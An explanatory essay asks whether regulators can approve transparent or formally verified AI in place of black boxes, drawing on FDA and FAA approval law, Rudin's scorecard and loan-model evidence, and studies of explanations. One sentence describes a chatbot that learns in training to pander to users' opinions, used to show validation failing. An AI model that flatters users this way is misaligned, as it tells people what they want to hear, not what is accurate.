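# Can regulators rely on verified, transparent AI systems instead of black-box models?

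## What do transparent, verified and certified mean?

Governments must approve an aircraft before it carries passengers and a drug before pharmacies sell it. AI models, which are programs that have usually learned from data how to turn inputs into outputs, are harder to approve this way. Often nobody outside the company that made a model, and sometimes nobody at all, can explain why it gives a particular answer. Some researchers and lawmakers therefore propose that regulators approve AI systems that people can read and check, and that anyone who wants to sell or use another kind should have to show why regulators should allow it.

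Some critics of black-box models want models that people can understand, while others want models that can be proved safe, and a system can have either property without the other. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin, in *Transparency, Explainability, Intellectual Property, & Copyright*, asks for models that people can understand. She would allow black boxes in decisions that deeply affect someone's life, such as bail, home loans and much of health care, only if nobody can build an equally accurate model that people can understand. She limits this rule to the kind of data found in a spreadsheet, and would make exceptions where a model is always right or where people can easily check its result. Judge, Nitzberg and Russell (2025), in *When code isn't law*, focus on deep learning, which trains many-layered neural networks. Such a network's behaviour emerges from training rather than intentional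 design, so in their view nobody can directly analyse, specify or audit it against a regulation. According to *When Code Isn't Law* (2024), a notice of the article from the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI), they propose containing the risks of today's opaque models, supporting research into provably safe designs, and introducing licensing and formal verification.

"Rely on" also has two senses. Usually it means that an agency approves a system somebody else built for use by a hospital, an airline or a bank. It can also mean that the agency uses AI itself. The legal scholar Aziz Huq gives the example of the US Transportation Security Administration, which must by law deploy body scanners trained to pick out travellers for further screening. Such an agency both buys the system and judges whether it is acceptable, and travellers cannot choose another agency to screen them.

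Three systems of very different sizes make useful test cases. 2HELPS2B, from Rudin's laboratory, is a hospital scorecard that estimates a critically ill patient's risk of a seizure by adding up points for features that neurologists read from brain measurements. A small neural network for aircraft collision avoidance takes the positions and speeds of two aircraft and advises whether to turn and in which direction. A general-purpose language model is a large model that can write text on almost any subject and may also operate other software.

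### Transparent models, black boxes and audits

A model is transparent, or "interpretable" as many researchers call it, if a qualified person can read and follow its whole path from input to output. A neurologist, for example, can follow the seizure scorecard, though most patients probably cannot. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, doubts that any single definition will serve every field and describes a spectrum. At one end are models small enough for a person to see how all the variables work together (she cites the old finding that people can hold about seven items in mind at once). At the other are models under some light constraint, such as requiring the output to rise whenever one particular input rises. The definition used here covers only the readable end.

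A black box is a model whose workings are secret, or too complex for anyone to follow even with full access. COMPAS, a commercial tool that American courts use in bail and parole decisions to predict whether someone will be arrested again, is secret. A court order can end secrecy, but it can't make a model less complex. Even when a developer has published all of a language model's internal numbers, nobody can trace an answer through billions of them.

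One common response to a black box is the post-hoc explanation, an account of its output produced afterwards with a second method. This account may not match what the model did. Rudin gives the example of ProPublica journalists who built a simple model to approximate COMPAS scores, found that their model depended on race, and accused COMPAS of the same. Rudin thinks the inference fails because age and criminal history correlate with race in the data, so an approximation can use race to reproduce the scores of a model that does not use it. She cannot say whether COMPAS uses race, since the model is secret. She also argues that a perfectly faithful explanation would be identical to the model, which would make the black box unnecessary. An explanation that agrees with the model 90% of the time is wrong in the other 10% of cases, and the user cannot tell which cases those are.

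An auditable system gives outsiders enough access, documentation and records to test claims about it, whether or not its model is transparent. ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2020), a standard vocabulary for people who check products against requirements, defines an audit as a process of obtaining relevant information about something and evaluating it objectively against specified requirements. A note adds that the requirements must exist before the audit starts. Access can help expose problems even when the system stays as complex as before. Rudin describes how a federal judge ordered New York City's medical examiner to disclose the source code of software that analysed mixtures of DNA from several people. Concerns about its accuracy then emerged, and the software eventually went out of use. In a later ruling, the judge cited estimates that the chance of a wrong conclusion was over 50%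 when the mixture contained DNA from four or more people.

Judge and colleagues use "audit" more narrowly when they write that nobody can directly audit a deep-learning system against regulations. An auditor can still test such a system's outputs, inspect its records and question its makers, but cannot read the model and compare it with the rule line by line.

### Specification, proof and purpose

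A specification is an exact statement of what a system must or must not do. Much of what regulators want starts out less exact. The ISO/IEC vocabulary defines a "specified requirement" as any stated need or expectation, whether detailed or general, so "the device shall be safe" would qualify, even though it is too vague for anyone to prove that a computer program meets it.

Formal verification is a mathematical proof that a system meets a specification for every input in a stated set. Write *f* for the model, *X* for the set of inputs and *R* for the requirement. The proof then establishes that

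for every *x* in *X*, *R*(*x*, *f*(*x*)) holds.

A test, by contrast, checks only a finite sample of inputs. For a very small model the difference disappears, because a test can cover every input. A scorecard with six yes-or-no items has 2⁶ = 64 possible combinations of answers, so a clerk could check in an afternoon that ticking another box never lowers the predicted risk. The collision-avoidance network takes distances, angles and speeds, which vary continuously, so a proof has to cover whole regions of inputs at once. In either case, the result shows only that the model meets *R* for inputs in *X*. Inputs outside *X*, and harms that *R* leaves out, remain as uncertain as before.

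"Verification" without the word "formal" often means something weaker than formal verification. *Singapore Consensus* (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025) is a statement of research priorities from an international meeting on AI safety. It counts as verification any "qualitative or quantitative justifications or guarantees" that a system meets its specification. A well-argued report on a set of tests could satisfy that definition.

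Validation is evidence that the specification is the right one and that the system does its job in real use. Song and colleagues describe verification as checking whether engineers built the system right, and validation as checking whether they built the right system. They illustrate the difference with a chatbot that is rewarded in training for answers users approve of, and learns to pander to each user's opinions. The chatbot does what it was trained to do, but the training target was wrong. For the seizure scorecard, validation would mean using records of new patients, from the wards where doctors use the card, to show that the predicted risks match actual outcomes.

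### Certification, and how the properties come apart

Certification is a decision by an authorised body that a system is acceptable for a stated use. In standards, the term has a stricter meaning. Gaia-X's *Certification*, from the documentation of a European data-infrastructure project, repeats the ISO/IEC definition of certification as third-party attestation. According to Gaia-X's *Attestation*, an attestation is a statement, based on a decision, that someone has demonstrated that the product fulfils the requirements; the statement itself carries no legal guarantee. A third party is independent of the supplier and has no interest in the product as a user. The ISO/IEC vocabulary lists regulators who protect consumers among the bodies that represent users, which would make a regulator's own check a second-party activity, and the vocabulary has no name for second-party attestation. Legislators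 ignore this distinction and call a government approval a certificate.

Transparency, verification and certification can each be present without the others. Rudin describes a list of three if-then rules that predicts rearrest from age and number of past crimes. She reports that it is about as accurate as COMPAS. The list is transparent because anyone can read it. Suppose a legislature required that the predicted risk never fall as the number of past crimes rises. A reader could check this in a minute, but the list is unverified until someone has written the requirement down and checked the list against it.

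The collision-avoidance network, by contrast, is opaque because it consists of many learned numbers that neither a pilot nor an inspector can interpret. It can still be verified for one exact property. For instance, a proof can establish that the network never advises the pilot to carry on as before when another aircraft is close, dead ahead and approaching.

A research group that completed such a proof would have a theorem but not a certificate. Under the U.S. Code's *Type certificates, production certificates, airworthiness certificates, and design and production organization certificates* (2019), the head of the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certifies a design after finding that it is properly designed and manufactured, performs properly and meets the agency's minimum standards. A theorem about one piece of advice in one situation is some evidence for that finding, but far from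 enough. A certificate doesn't imply a proof, either. *Certified Safe* (2024), a proposal for licensing the most capable AI models, describes how aircraft makers win approval largely through ground and flight tests on prototypes.

### Two things called verification

So far "verification" has meant establishing something about a system, but it can also mean confirming a statement that somebody has made. The ISO/IEC vocabulary defines verification as "confirmation of truthfulness" through objective evidence, and notes that it can apply to claims about past events or results already obtained. In the same vocabulary, validation confirms that a claim about an intended future use is plausible. ISO (2019), the standard for organisations that do this work, makes the same distinction between claims that are "truthfully stated" and those that are plausible.

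Suppose a company reports that it tested a diagnostic model on 10,000 patients and the model missed 2% of cases. To verify the claim, an inspector obtains the patient records, confirms that they are real and that the tested model is the one on sale, and repeats the count. If everything agrees, the claim is true, but this doesn't prove how the model will behave with the next patient, and 2% may still be too many. Even when a developer provides a correct mathematical proof about a model, the regulator still needs to check that it applies to the version on sale, because the company might have released a later one.

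It also matters who does the checking. In the ISO/IEC vocabulary, a check by the supplier is a first-party activity, even if the supplier hires a consultant to do it and controls the work. A company can therefore announce that its system was "externally verified" when the check was first-party under the standard.

### Approval before sale

Most proposals to favour readable or provable AI borrow from an older system called approval regulation. *Certified Safe* defines it as requiring a regulator's explicit consent before a firm can sell a product, based on experiments that demonstrate the product's safety. The United States adopted this system for drugs after a mass poisoning in 1937. The S.E. Massengill company had shipped 633 crates of a liquid medicine after checking its flavour, appearance and fragrance, but no one had tested it for toxicity. It contained a poison used as antifreeze, and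 more than 100 people died. In 1938 Congress passed an act that made firms submit evidence of safety before selling a new drug and gave the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) 60 days to refuse. Amendments in 1962 extended this period to 180 days and introduced clinical trials of effectiveness as well as safety.

The applicant is normally the firm that wants to sell the product. For medical devices in the highest risk class, the U.S. Code requires an application with full reports of every safety and effectiveness investigation that the applicant knows of or reasonably should know of. The application must also describe the device's components, principles of operation and manufacturing methods, and include the proposed labelling. In aviation, the FAA may run tests itself or require the applicant to run them. An applicant may also organise its evidence as a safety case, a structured argument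 that a system is safe enough for a stated use. A system already in service elsewhere may have a safety record, a measured history of its failures and amount of use.

The applicant bears the burden of proof, so the FDA does not have to show that a device is dangerous in order to refuse it. The agency must refuse a device if there is "a lack of a showing of reasonable assurance" that it is safe under the conditions on its label, and the same test applies to effectiveness. Reasonable assurance requires much less than mathematical proof. The other grounds for refusal concern manufacturing, misleading labels and failure to meet a performance standard. Opacity is not among them, so a rule against black boxes would add a new ground.

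The applicant receives permission for a particular product in a particular use. The FDA judges a medical device by the conditions of use on its proposed label, and can restrict its sale and distribution. Engineers use the term "operating domain" for the conditions in which an automated system is approved to work. In aviation law, a type certificate covers a design, a production certificate allows a manufacturer to make copies of it, and an airworthiness certificate covers a single aircraft after inspection. The maker of an approved medical device needs a supplementary approval for most changes that affect safety or effectiveness, unless the change follows a plan that the FDA has approved in advance. Makers who update their software every few weeks depend heavily on that exception.

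The FDA also withdraws approval when it finds that a device is unsafe or ineffective under the conditions on its label. The federal regulation, eCFR's *Withdrawal of approval of a PMA* (premarket approval application), also allows the agency to act when the holder has not met a condition of the approval, or when a study essential to the safety case broke the rules for laboratory work and the lapse undermines its results. The agency may use information from any source, not just the applicant. It must offer the holder a hearing before it withdraws an approval, then state each ground in its order and publish a notice. The U.S. Code also allows temporary suspension of an approval.

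## Are transparent models as accurate as black boxes?

Rudin's case against black boxes depends on a claim about accuracy. She made this claim to the US Senate in a position paper for the last of Majority Leader Chuck Schumer's AI Insight Forums, in November 2023. The session was closed, but Schumer shared the participants' papers, according to WRAL TechWire's *AI safety is imperative* (2023).

Rudin separates spreadsheet data, which researchers call tabular, from raw data such as images and speech. Tabular problems usually involve uncertain outcomes, such as whether someone will commit a crime after leaving prison. For these, she says, a model small enough to fit on an index card can be as accurate as deep learning. Raw-data problems usually have a definite answer, such as whether a photograph contains a chair. A good classifier should be right about these more than 99% of the time, and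 complex models do much better than simple ones.

Two years later, Rudin (2025), in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*, emphasized uncertainty more than the format of the data. She calls a problem "noisy" if two cases with identical inputs can turn out differently. No model can be right every time on such a problem, and she argues that extra complexity then helps very little.

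### The seizure scorecard

Her main example is 2HELPS2B, the hospital scorecard for seizure risk. Struck, Ustun and colleagues (2017), in *Association of an Electroencephalography-Based Risk Score With Seizure Probability in Hospitalized Patients*, built it from 5,427 electroencephalograms (EEGs, recordings of the brain's electrical activity) of 4,772 patients at three hospitals. A neurologist answers six questions and adds up the points:

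- Are there brief bursts of rhythmic discharges? (2 points)
- Are there certain repeating patterns on one side of the brain, or independent ones on both sides? (1 point)
- Has the patient had a seizure before? (1 point)
- Are there isolated spikes or sharp waves typical of epilepsy? (1 point)
- Does any repeating pattern occur more than twice a second? (1 point)
- Does a repeating pattern have extra rhythmic, sharp or fast activity on top of it? (1 point)

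The total, *s*, runs from 0 to 7, and the published risks fit the formula 1/(1 + e^(3−*s*)). Each extra point therefore multiplies the odds of a seizure by about 2.7.

A later study tested the card on people whose records had played no part in building it. Struck, Tabaeizadeh Fesharaki and colleagues (2020), in *Assessment of the Validity of the 2HELPS2B Score*, used 2,111 patients from six centres and found that the predictions held up well:

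| Score | Predicted risk | Seizures among original patients | Seizures among new patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5% or less | 3% | 4% |
| 1 | 12% | 12% | 15% |
| 2 | 27% | 34% | 34% |
| 3 | 50% | 52% | 55% |
| 4 | 73% | 71% | 75% |
| 5 or more | 88% or more | 84% | 93% |

The average error in predicted risk was 4.0%, within the 5% limit the researchers had set for clinical use. The area under the curve (AUC) was 0.804, against 0.819 in the original study. AUC is the chance that a model gives a higher score to a random patient who had a seizure than to a random patient who did not, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. The card also worked when neurologists scored only the first hour of a recording. The researchers could then recommend that monitoring stop after that hour for patients who scored 0, and last at least 12 hours for those who scored 1 and 24 hours for those who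 scored higher.

*Predicting Seizure Risk from Routine Electroencephalographs in Medical Intensive Care Units* (Hsiao, Chang and colleagues, 2025) tested the card in Taiwan on much shorter recordings, mostly 20 to 30 minutes long. The AUC for seizures within a day was 0.881, and no patient with a score of 0 had a seizure in that time. At the paper's recommended cutoff, a score of 2, the card missed about 30% of the recordings that were followed by a seizure. The study covered only one hospital, and only five recordings scored 4 or more.

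The card therefore works, but Rudin made a stronger claim to the Senate, that it is as accurate as any black box anyone could build from the same patient data. The 2017 study did not test that claim, because Struck and colleagues compared the card only with logistic regression, a standard statistical method that multiplies each input by a weight and adds the results. Under the same limits on size, logistic regression had a similar AUC (0.821) but much less accurate risk percentages. Without those limits, it used 21 variables and reached an AUC of 0.837. The confidence intervals overlap, so the difference may be due to chance. If the difference is real, doctors who use the card lose about 0.02 of AUC in exchange for a score they can add up in their heads.

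The card also leaves the hardest part to a trained person, who has to look at hours of brain waves and recognise the patterns before any points can be added up. A neural network that reads the raw recording does a different job, and comparing models on a table of the trained person's answers cannot show which approach finds more seizures.

### How researchers build models that people can read

Doctors have used point systems for decades, and have often made them by fitting a regression and rounding the weights to whole numbers. Rounding can make the predicted risks inaccurate. RiskSLIM, the method behind 2HELPS2B, avoids rounding by searching directly for the best logistic regression with at most six inputs and whole-number weights between −10 and 10.

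A decision tree is a series of questions, each depending on the last answer, that ends at a "leaf" holding the prediction. CART, the classic method from 1984, picks a good question at each step and later prunes the tree, but never optimises the tree as a whole. Leo Breiman, a statistician who helped create CART, wrote in 2001 that accuracy generally requires complexity. Rudin thinks he confused the trees CART could find with the best trees that exist. Newer programs search for the tree that best balances errors against the number of leaves, which she thinks computers in 1984 could not have done.

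A generalised additive model, or GAM, gives each input its own curve and adds up the results:

score = *b* + *f*₁(*x*₁) + *f*₂(*x*₂) + … + *f*ₖ(*x*ₖ)

A reader can plot every curve in a generalized additive model (GAM). In a plain linear model, an extra year of age must change the predicted risk of reoffending by the same amount at 20 as at 60. A GAM can let the predicted risk fall through early adulthood and then level off, which is closer to how people behave.

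Rule sets are another option. *Boolean Decision Rules via Column Generation* (Dash, Günlük and Wei, 2018) describes an IBM method that learns rules of the form "(A and B) or (C and D)". Compared with three rival methods, it gave the best balance of accuracy and simplicity on 7 of 15 datasets. The balance matters because making a readable model shorter can make it less accurate.

### Loans and rearrests

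The best-known test on loan data began as a contest about explanations. In 2018 the credit-scoring company FICO, with Google and several universities, asked entrants to predict whether applicants for home-equity credit lines would fall at least 90 days behind on payments within two years. The data covered about 10,000 applications, with 23 facts about each applicant's credit history. Rudin recalls that the organisers did not believe an accurate readable model was possible, so they told entrants to build a black box and explain it. In its announcement, FICO instead described the task as building models that were both accurate and explainable. FICO also said that the winning team scored highest on how useful its explanations were to a data scientist and how quickly a data scientist could get through them, so the prizes are weak evidence about accuracy.

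Rudin's team at Duke University entered a readable model and received a special award. *A Holistic Approach to Interpretability in Financial Lending* (2021) describes the model, which sorts the 23 inputs into ten groups, such as length of credit history. A small scorecard for each group predicts the chance of default, and a second layer weights and combines the ten results. The team also designed the model so that the predicted risk never falls when a recognised risk factor gets worse, as lenders require.

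A later paper, *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models* (Rudin, Zhong and colleagues, 2024), compared seven types of model on the FICO data. The Duke model was right 73.8% of the time, logistic regression 73.1%, boosted trees (many small trees that correct one another's errors) 72.3%, an eight-layer neural network 72.2%, and a random forest (another large collection of trees) 69.7%. These figures vary by about two percentage points between test samples, so the ranking means little, but no black box had an advantage. A single tree with seven leaves, which a computer found in about eight seconds, and a GAM with 11 inputs were each right about 72% of the time.

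This is good evidence for one kind of data. The Duke team pointed out in *An Interpretable Model with Globally Consistent Explanations for Credit Risk* (2018) that each of the 23 inputs was already meaningful in itself, and that most algorithms perform almost equally well on such data. Somebody had already condensed each borrower's history into useful summaries, much as the neurologist does for the seizure card.

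The evidence on rearrest is thinner. If Rudin is right that her three-rule list is as accurate as COMPAS, American courts gain no accuracy from using a secret tool. Another black box might still do better, since COMPAS may be a mediocre one. Rudin and colleagues also searched for every small decision tree that is nearly as good as the best one on the dataset used in the COMPAS debate, and they display 1,365 of them. Someone who objects to a tree because it uses a person's age, for instance, can look for another that doesn't.

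### Why a simple model often exists

Breiman called this abundance of good models the Rashomon effect, after a Japanese film in which witnesses give four different accounts of one murder. The Rashomon set is the set of models that perform almost as well as the best one. Write *F* for the family of models under consideration, *f*\* for the member with the fewest errors on the data, and θ for the extra error that the user will tolerate. The set is then

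{ *f* in *F* : error(*f*) ≤ error(*f*\*) + θ }

If the best loan model is wrong 27% of the time and the bank will accept one more percentage point of error, every model with an error rate up to 28% belongs to the set. Models in the set can work in very different ways. When Rudin and colleagues scrambled one of the FICO inputs, an outside estimate of the applicant's risk, the boosted trees' loss (a measure of prediction error) rose by 18%, but the Duke model's rose by only 1%.

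According to *On the Existence of Simpler Machine Learning Models* (2019), it is sometimes possible to prove that the Rashomon set contains a simple model before anyone has found it. Suppose that every complex model has a simple neighbour that makes nearly the same predictions. If the Rashomon set is large enough to include a good complex model and everything close to it, it must also include the simple neighbour. The argument depends mostly on the assumption that such neighbours exist. Rudin and colleagues support this assumption by noting that a collection of boosted trees is always equivalent to one deeper tree, but a very deep tree may be no easier to read than the collection.

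*A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise* (Semenova, Chen and colleagues, 2023) explains why uncertain outcomes should make the set of near-best models large relative to the family. Random outcomes make a model's measured performance less stable. For example, if a model is wrong in 10% of cases, the variance of its error on a single case is 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09. If chance flips 20% of the outcomes, its error rate rises to 26% and the variance to about 0.19. A good result on past data is then more likely to be luck, and complex models benefit most from that luck because they have the most freedom to fit the data. An analyst who checks the model on fresh data will notice the drop in performance and switch to a simpler family. A larger share of the models in the simpler family are close to the best, because the number of bad models grows faster with complexity than the number of good ones. Semenova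 and colleagues observed this larger share in simpler families in 19 datasets, and proved it for decision trees under certain assumptions.

None of this guarantees a simple, accurate model for any particular dataset. Noise also depends on which inputs the dataset includes. Whether someone is rearrested may look close to random given only their age and criminal record, but less random if the data also shows whether they found a job. The theory doesn't rule out that a black box might beat a scorecard by using more information, such as a whole brain recording.

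### Newer black boxes for tables

Rudin wrote in 2025 that complex neural networks hadn't made progress on many noisy problems, and that they couldn't. Since then neural networks have improved quickly on tabular data as a whole. Researchers compare methods on TabArena, a shared collection of 51 datasets, using Elo ratings, as in chess. A 400-point lead means ten-to-one odds of winning a head-to-head comparison. In a table from the benchmark's first paper, *TabArena* (2025), a neural network called RealMLP led with 1569, barely ahead of a well-tuned set of boosted trees with 1532.

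The leaders in 2026 are tabular foundation models, large neural networks that have already trained on many other tables. They can read a new table's past cases and predict the missing outcomes with little or no further training. *TabPFN-3* (2026), a report by the developers of one such model, gives it a rating of 1660 on the 38 datasets that involve sorting cases into categories, against 1604 for the previous version. *TabPFN-3.5* (2026) reports that the successor, released a few months later, scores 1866 on all 51 datasets and TabPFN-3 scores 1631, so the newer model should win about four in five comparisons between them. Developers have an interest in such results, but *TabAbax* (2026), a report on a different model, gives TabPFN-3.5 almost the same rating, 1859, in a ranking of 99 methods. Another foundation model, Kumo-Tabular, tops that ranking with 1957.

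Elo ratings show how often a method wins, but not by how much. TabArena also reports "improvability", which is roughly the share of a method's error that the best method on each dataset would have avoided. *TabAbax* reports improvability of 4.4% for Kumo-Tabular, 7.6% for TabPFN-3.5 and 13.0% for TabPFN-2.6, which was near the top earlier in the year. For a loan model that is wrong 27% of the time, removing a tenth of the errors would lower that rate to about 24%. Both the bank and the applicants wrongly refused by the less accurate model would want that improvement.

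These results weaken Rudin's claim but don't refute it. The models at the top of these tables are all unreadable, but the rankings average over many kinds of problem, and Rudin makes her claim only for noisy ones, where there may be little accuracy left to gain. The FICO comparison used older black boxes, and the seizure study used none. A fair test would compare the 2026 models with the best scorecards, trees and GAMs on the FICO and seizure datasets, with the same borrowers or patients held back for testing. If the new models were even one percentage point more accurate, a rule that bans black boxes only where an equally accurate readable model exists would allow them.

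### Images and text

Rudin accepts that images need complex models, but thinks designers can often build a complex network whose reasoning people can follow. Her example is ProtoPNet, which identifies birds from photographs. It compares parts of the bird in the picture with prototypes, which are parts of typical birds of each species, and scores how similar they are. It then adds up the scores for each species and picks the species with the highest total. A user who asks why the network chose "clay-colored sparrow" can look at the matching parts side by side. Rudin says that such networks are as accurate as black boxes and could work for medical images, though her Senate paper gives no figures for ProtoPNet.

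By the definition used here, ProtoPNet is only partly transparent. A user can follow the comparison and the addition, but the similarity score comes from a deep network that turns each part of the picture into a long list of numbers, a step nobody can interpret. Two patches count as similar if their numbers are close. A bird expert may assume that the network has matched the stripes on a wing when it has matched the colour, the lighting or the blur of the background. One way to check is to change a single property, such as the colour, and see whether the score changes.

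A medical example comes closer to a real substitute. INFORMS (2026), a professional society for analytics, reports on a talk in which Rudin described a model that detects signs of risk in breast images. Her team found that it depended heavily on differences between the left and right breast. They replaced opaque parts of the model with explicit comparisons of the two sides, and the much simpler model performed "nearly as well". INFORMS doesn't say how much accuracy was lost.

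Matching black boxes with transparent models is even harder for text. Rudin lists language generation among the fields that benefit from extremely complex models, and her Senate paper offers no readable replacement. Language also fits her theory poorly. Predicting the next word is a noisy problem because many different words could follow, yet large models do it far better than small ones. One likely reason is the amount of data. In the mathematics of Semenova and colleagues, noise matters less as the number of examples grows. Language models train on enormous amounts of text, whereas a hospital may have data on a few thousand patients.

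A designer could still try to make a language model more readable from the start, for example by removing most of its internal connections or by forcing it to reason using a list of concepts that people have named. Either choice restricts what the model can compute. If the designer adds an unrestricted channel to recover the lost ability, some of the reasoning becomes hidden again. Even a model with far fewer connections might have too many for a person to fully trace how it reached an answer.

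The table shows how far a transparent model could replace a black box in each of these tasks.

| Task | Transparent option | Cost in accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Seizure risk, from patterns a neurologist has identified | 2HELPS2B | Perhaps 0.02 of AUC against a larger regression; Struck and colleagues tested no black box |
| Loan default, from credit records | Duke's two-layer model, a seven-leaf tree or a GAM | None that Rudin and colleagues could measure against older black boxes |
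| Rearrest, from age and criminal record | A list of three rules | About none against COMPAS, according to Rudin |
| Other predictions from tables | Scorecards, trees, GAMs and rule sets | Probably small where outcomes are noisy; uncertain against the foundation models of 2026 |
| Risk signs in breast images | A simpler model that compares left and right | Some, of unstated size, according to INFORMS |
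| Recognising objects in photographs | ProtoPNet, which is only partly transparent | None, according to Rudin, who gives no figures |
| Writing text on any subject | None that Rudin proposes | Does not apply |

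## Does inspecting a model show whether it is safe?

Supporters of transparent models also argue that people who can read a model will find faults that tests miss. Their best-known example is from a mid-1990s pneumonia project.

### The asthma rule

*Intelligible Models for HealthCare*, by Caruana, Lou and colleagues (2015), describes a project to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the others at home. Neural networks were the most accurate models, with an AUC of 0.86 on one dataset, against 0.77 for logistic regression. The researchers also tried a less accurate program that learned readable rules. One of these rules was that pneumonia patients with a history of asthma had a lower risk of dying.

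The pattern was real because hospitals usually sent pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, where treatment worked so well that they died less often than other pneumonia patients. A hospital that used the pattern to decide whom to admit would have sent home some of the people who most needed treatment. An ordinary test on held-back records would not have exposed the fault. The asthma patients in those records had received the same intensive care, so the rule would have made the predictions more accurate on the test.

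The researchers assumed that the neural networks had learned that asthma lowers risk. They knew several ways to repair this, such as retraining without asthma patients, but they could not tell what else needed repair. Pregnant women, for instance, might also have received unusually aggressive care. The researchers therefore decided not to use the networks on patients and chose logistic regression instead. It had learned the same pattern, but they could fix that by changing one weight.

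Caruana and colleagues later trained a GAM, with ten extra terms for pairs of inputs, on one of the project's datasets, which covered 14,199 patients. Its AUC was 0.857, slightly above the 0.849 of the better of two black-box models. A graph clearly showed the asthma effect, and the graphs for chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain looked suspicious in the same way. Caruana and colleagues suspected that these patients had also received earlier or more aggressive care, but the graphs could not confirm this, so somebody would have to investigate how hospitals had treated them.

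Whether the asthma term is a fault depends on how the model is used. In the talk *Friends Don't Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models*, Caruana (2022) called the unrepaired model a good one for health insurers. An insurer wants to know what happens to patients under the care they normally get, whereas a doctor needs to know what would happen without that care.

### The DNA software

The DNA software Rudin described to the Senate was the Forensic Statistical Tool, or FST. It compared the probability of a DNA mixture if a suspect had contributed to it with the probability if the suspect had not. New York City's medical examiner used it in about 1,350 criminal cases starting in 2011. ProPublica reported that a state panel had unanimously recommended it in 2010 without access to its source code.

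Soon after the laboratory started using FST, its staff found a problem with the mathematics, took the program offline and rewrote parts of it. According to ProPublica's *Federal Judge Unseals New York Crime Lab's Software for Analyzing DNA Evidence*, they ran a "performance check" on the new version but did not repeat the full validation study or tell the state commission about the change.

Federal judge Valerie Caproni ordered the laboratory to show the code to a defendant's expert in 2016 (date from The Markup's *Powerful DNA Software Used in Hundreds of Criminal Cases Faces New Scrutiny*, 2021). The expert, computer scientist Nathaniel Adams, found a function that discarded data under certain circumstances. *Independent Testing of Software Used in the Criminal Justice System* describes this function as contrary to the method the laboratory had presented in testimony and peer-reviewed publications.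 The laboratory called Adams's criticisms stylistic and defended its calculations as reliable.

Matthews, Babaeianjelodar and colleagues, including Adams, measured the effect on samples from the laboratory's own validation study (*The Right To Confront Your Accusers*, 2019). The function discarded data in 104 of 439 samples, which skewed the results towards including people whose DNA was not in the sample.

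Rudin says the disclosure ended the use of FST, but the laboratory denies that the program was deficient and says it switched programs because FBI standards had changed. Buckleton and Curran (2020), in *Clarification of the facts around locus dropping in the FST software*, add that validation covered only mixtures from two or three people. The error estimate of over 50% that Rudin quotes is for mixtures from four or more.

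FST was an ordinary program that people had written line by line, so once Adams had the code, he could read it and find the function that discarded data. The case is good evidence for giving experts access to software, but it doesn't show that access would be enough for a language model, which nobody can read that way.

### Do readable models make people better checkers?

Specialists found both faults because they searched for them. A doctor or official who uses a model every day has other work to do and may not notice the model's errors.

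*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reports four experiments in which 3,800 people recruited online estimated the prices of New York apartments with help from a model. In the first experiment, which had 1,250 participants, some people saw the model's formula and others saw only its predictions. The formula had either two inputs or eight. Everyone saw the same apartments, and everyone except a control group that had no model saw the same predicted prices.

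People who saw the two-input formula were the best at guessing the model's predictions. On ordinary apartments, they followed its advice no more closely than people with the eight-input black box, although doing so would have made their estimates more accurate. The study also included an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. The model added $350,000 for each bathroom regardless of the number of bedrooms, so the two extra bathrooms raised the price by $700,000. People who could see this figure on the screen corrected the inflated price less than people who could not.

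The second experiment, with 750 people and prices closer to the American average, gave the same result. In the third, 1,000 people wrote down their own estimates before they saw the model, and the difference disappeared. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected that the numbers in the formula had distracted people from the apartment's odd layout. In the fourth experiment, half of the 800 participants saw a warning that the apartment was unusual. The formula again made people worse at correcting the price if they had not seen the warning, but it made no significant difference if they had.

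The participants were laypeople who earned at most $2.50, and all worked on apartment prices, so trained inspectors might do better. The researchers could see from the formula that it would overvalue bathrooms, and they used this to design the trap. An agency's examiners are in a similar position to the researchers because they have the time and a reason to search for failures. People who use the model after approval may behave more like the participants. A developer could test a warning for unusual cases on those users before asking for approval.

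Later evidence is mixed. *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion with Transparency* (2025) reports an experiment with 280 people, some of whom saw how much each input contributed to a readable model's prediction. Those who did made slightly smaller errors but were not reliably more willing to use the model.

More studies have tested explanations that accompany a prediction. *Does Explainable Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?* (Alufaisan and Marusich, 2020) found that a prediction usually helped people decide correctly, but found no conclusive evidence that adding an explanation helped further. The results are worse when the AI is wrong. *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* (2025), a review, describes a study in which explanations made over 1,500 people more likely to accept recommendations, including incorrect ones. *Beyond Explainable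 AI (XAI)* (2026) cites a study of 457 clinicians who diagnosed acute respiratory failure. Seeing a biased model's predictions and explanations lowered their accuracy by 9.1 percentage points, and the explanations did not help them recognise the bias.

More explanation can also do more harm when the model is wrong. In *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), human raters worked with different amounts of help from a model. When the model was wrong and they saw its evidence, reasoning and judgments, their odds of giving the correct label fell by more than half compared with working alone. When they saw only its overall judgment, the drop was smaller and could have been due to chance.

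One proposed reason, cited in *Justified or Just Convincing?* (2026), is that explanations rarely help people verify whether an answer is correct. The seizure scorecard may do better. If it adds a point for isolated spikes, the neurologist can check the recording for them.

### Why explanations are weaker evidence than the model

Rudin's objection that an explanation is only an approximation applies to two popular methods, LIME and SHAP. LIME fits a simple model to the black box's behaviour around a single case. SHAP assigns each input a share of the prediction.

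Methods that assign credit to a model's inputs can give different answers even for a very simple model. Suppose a black box raises an alarm only if a patient has both a fever and low blood pressure, and this patient has both. One method removes each symptom in turn. Removing either one stops the alarm, so each gets full credit. A second method starts with a healthy patient and adds each symptom alone. Neither triggers the alarm, so neither gets any credit. SHAP averages over the possible orders of adding the symptoms and gives each half the credit. All three calculations are correct, but none shows that the alarm requires both symptoms, which anyone who could read the model would see immediately.

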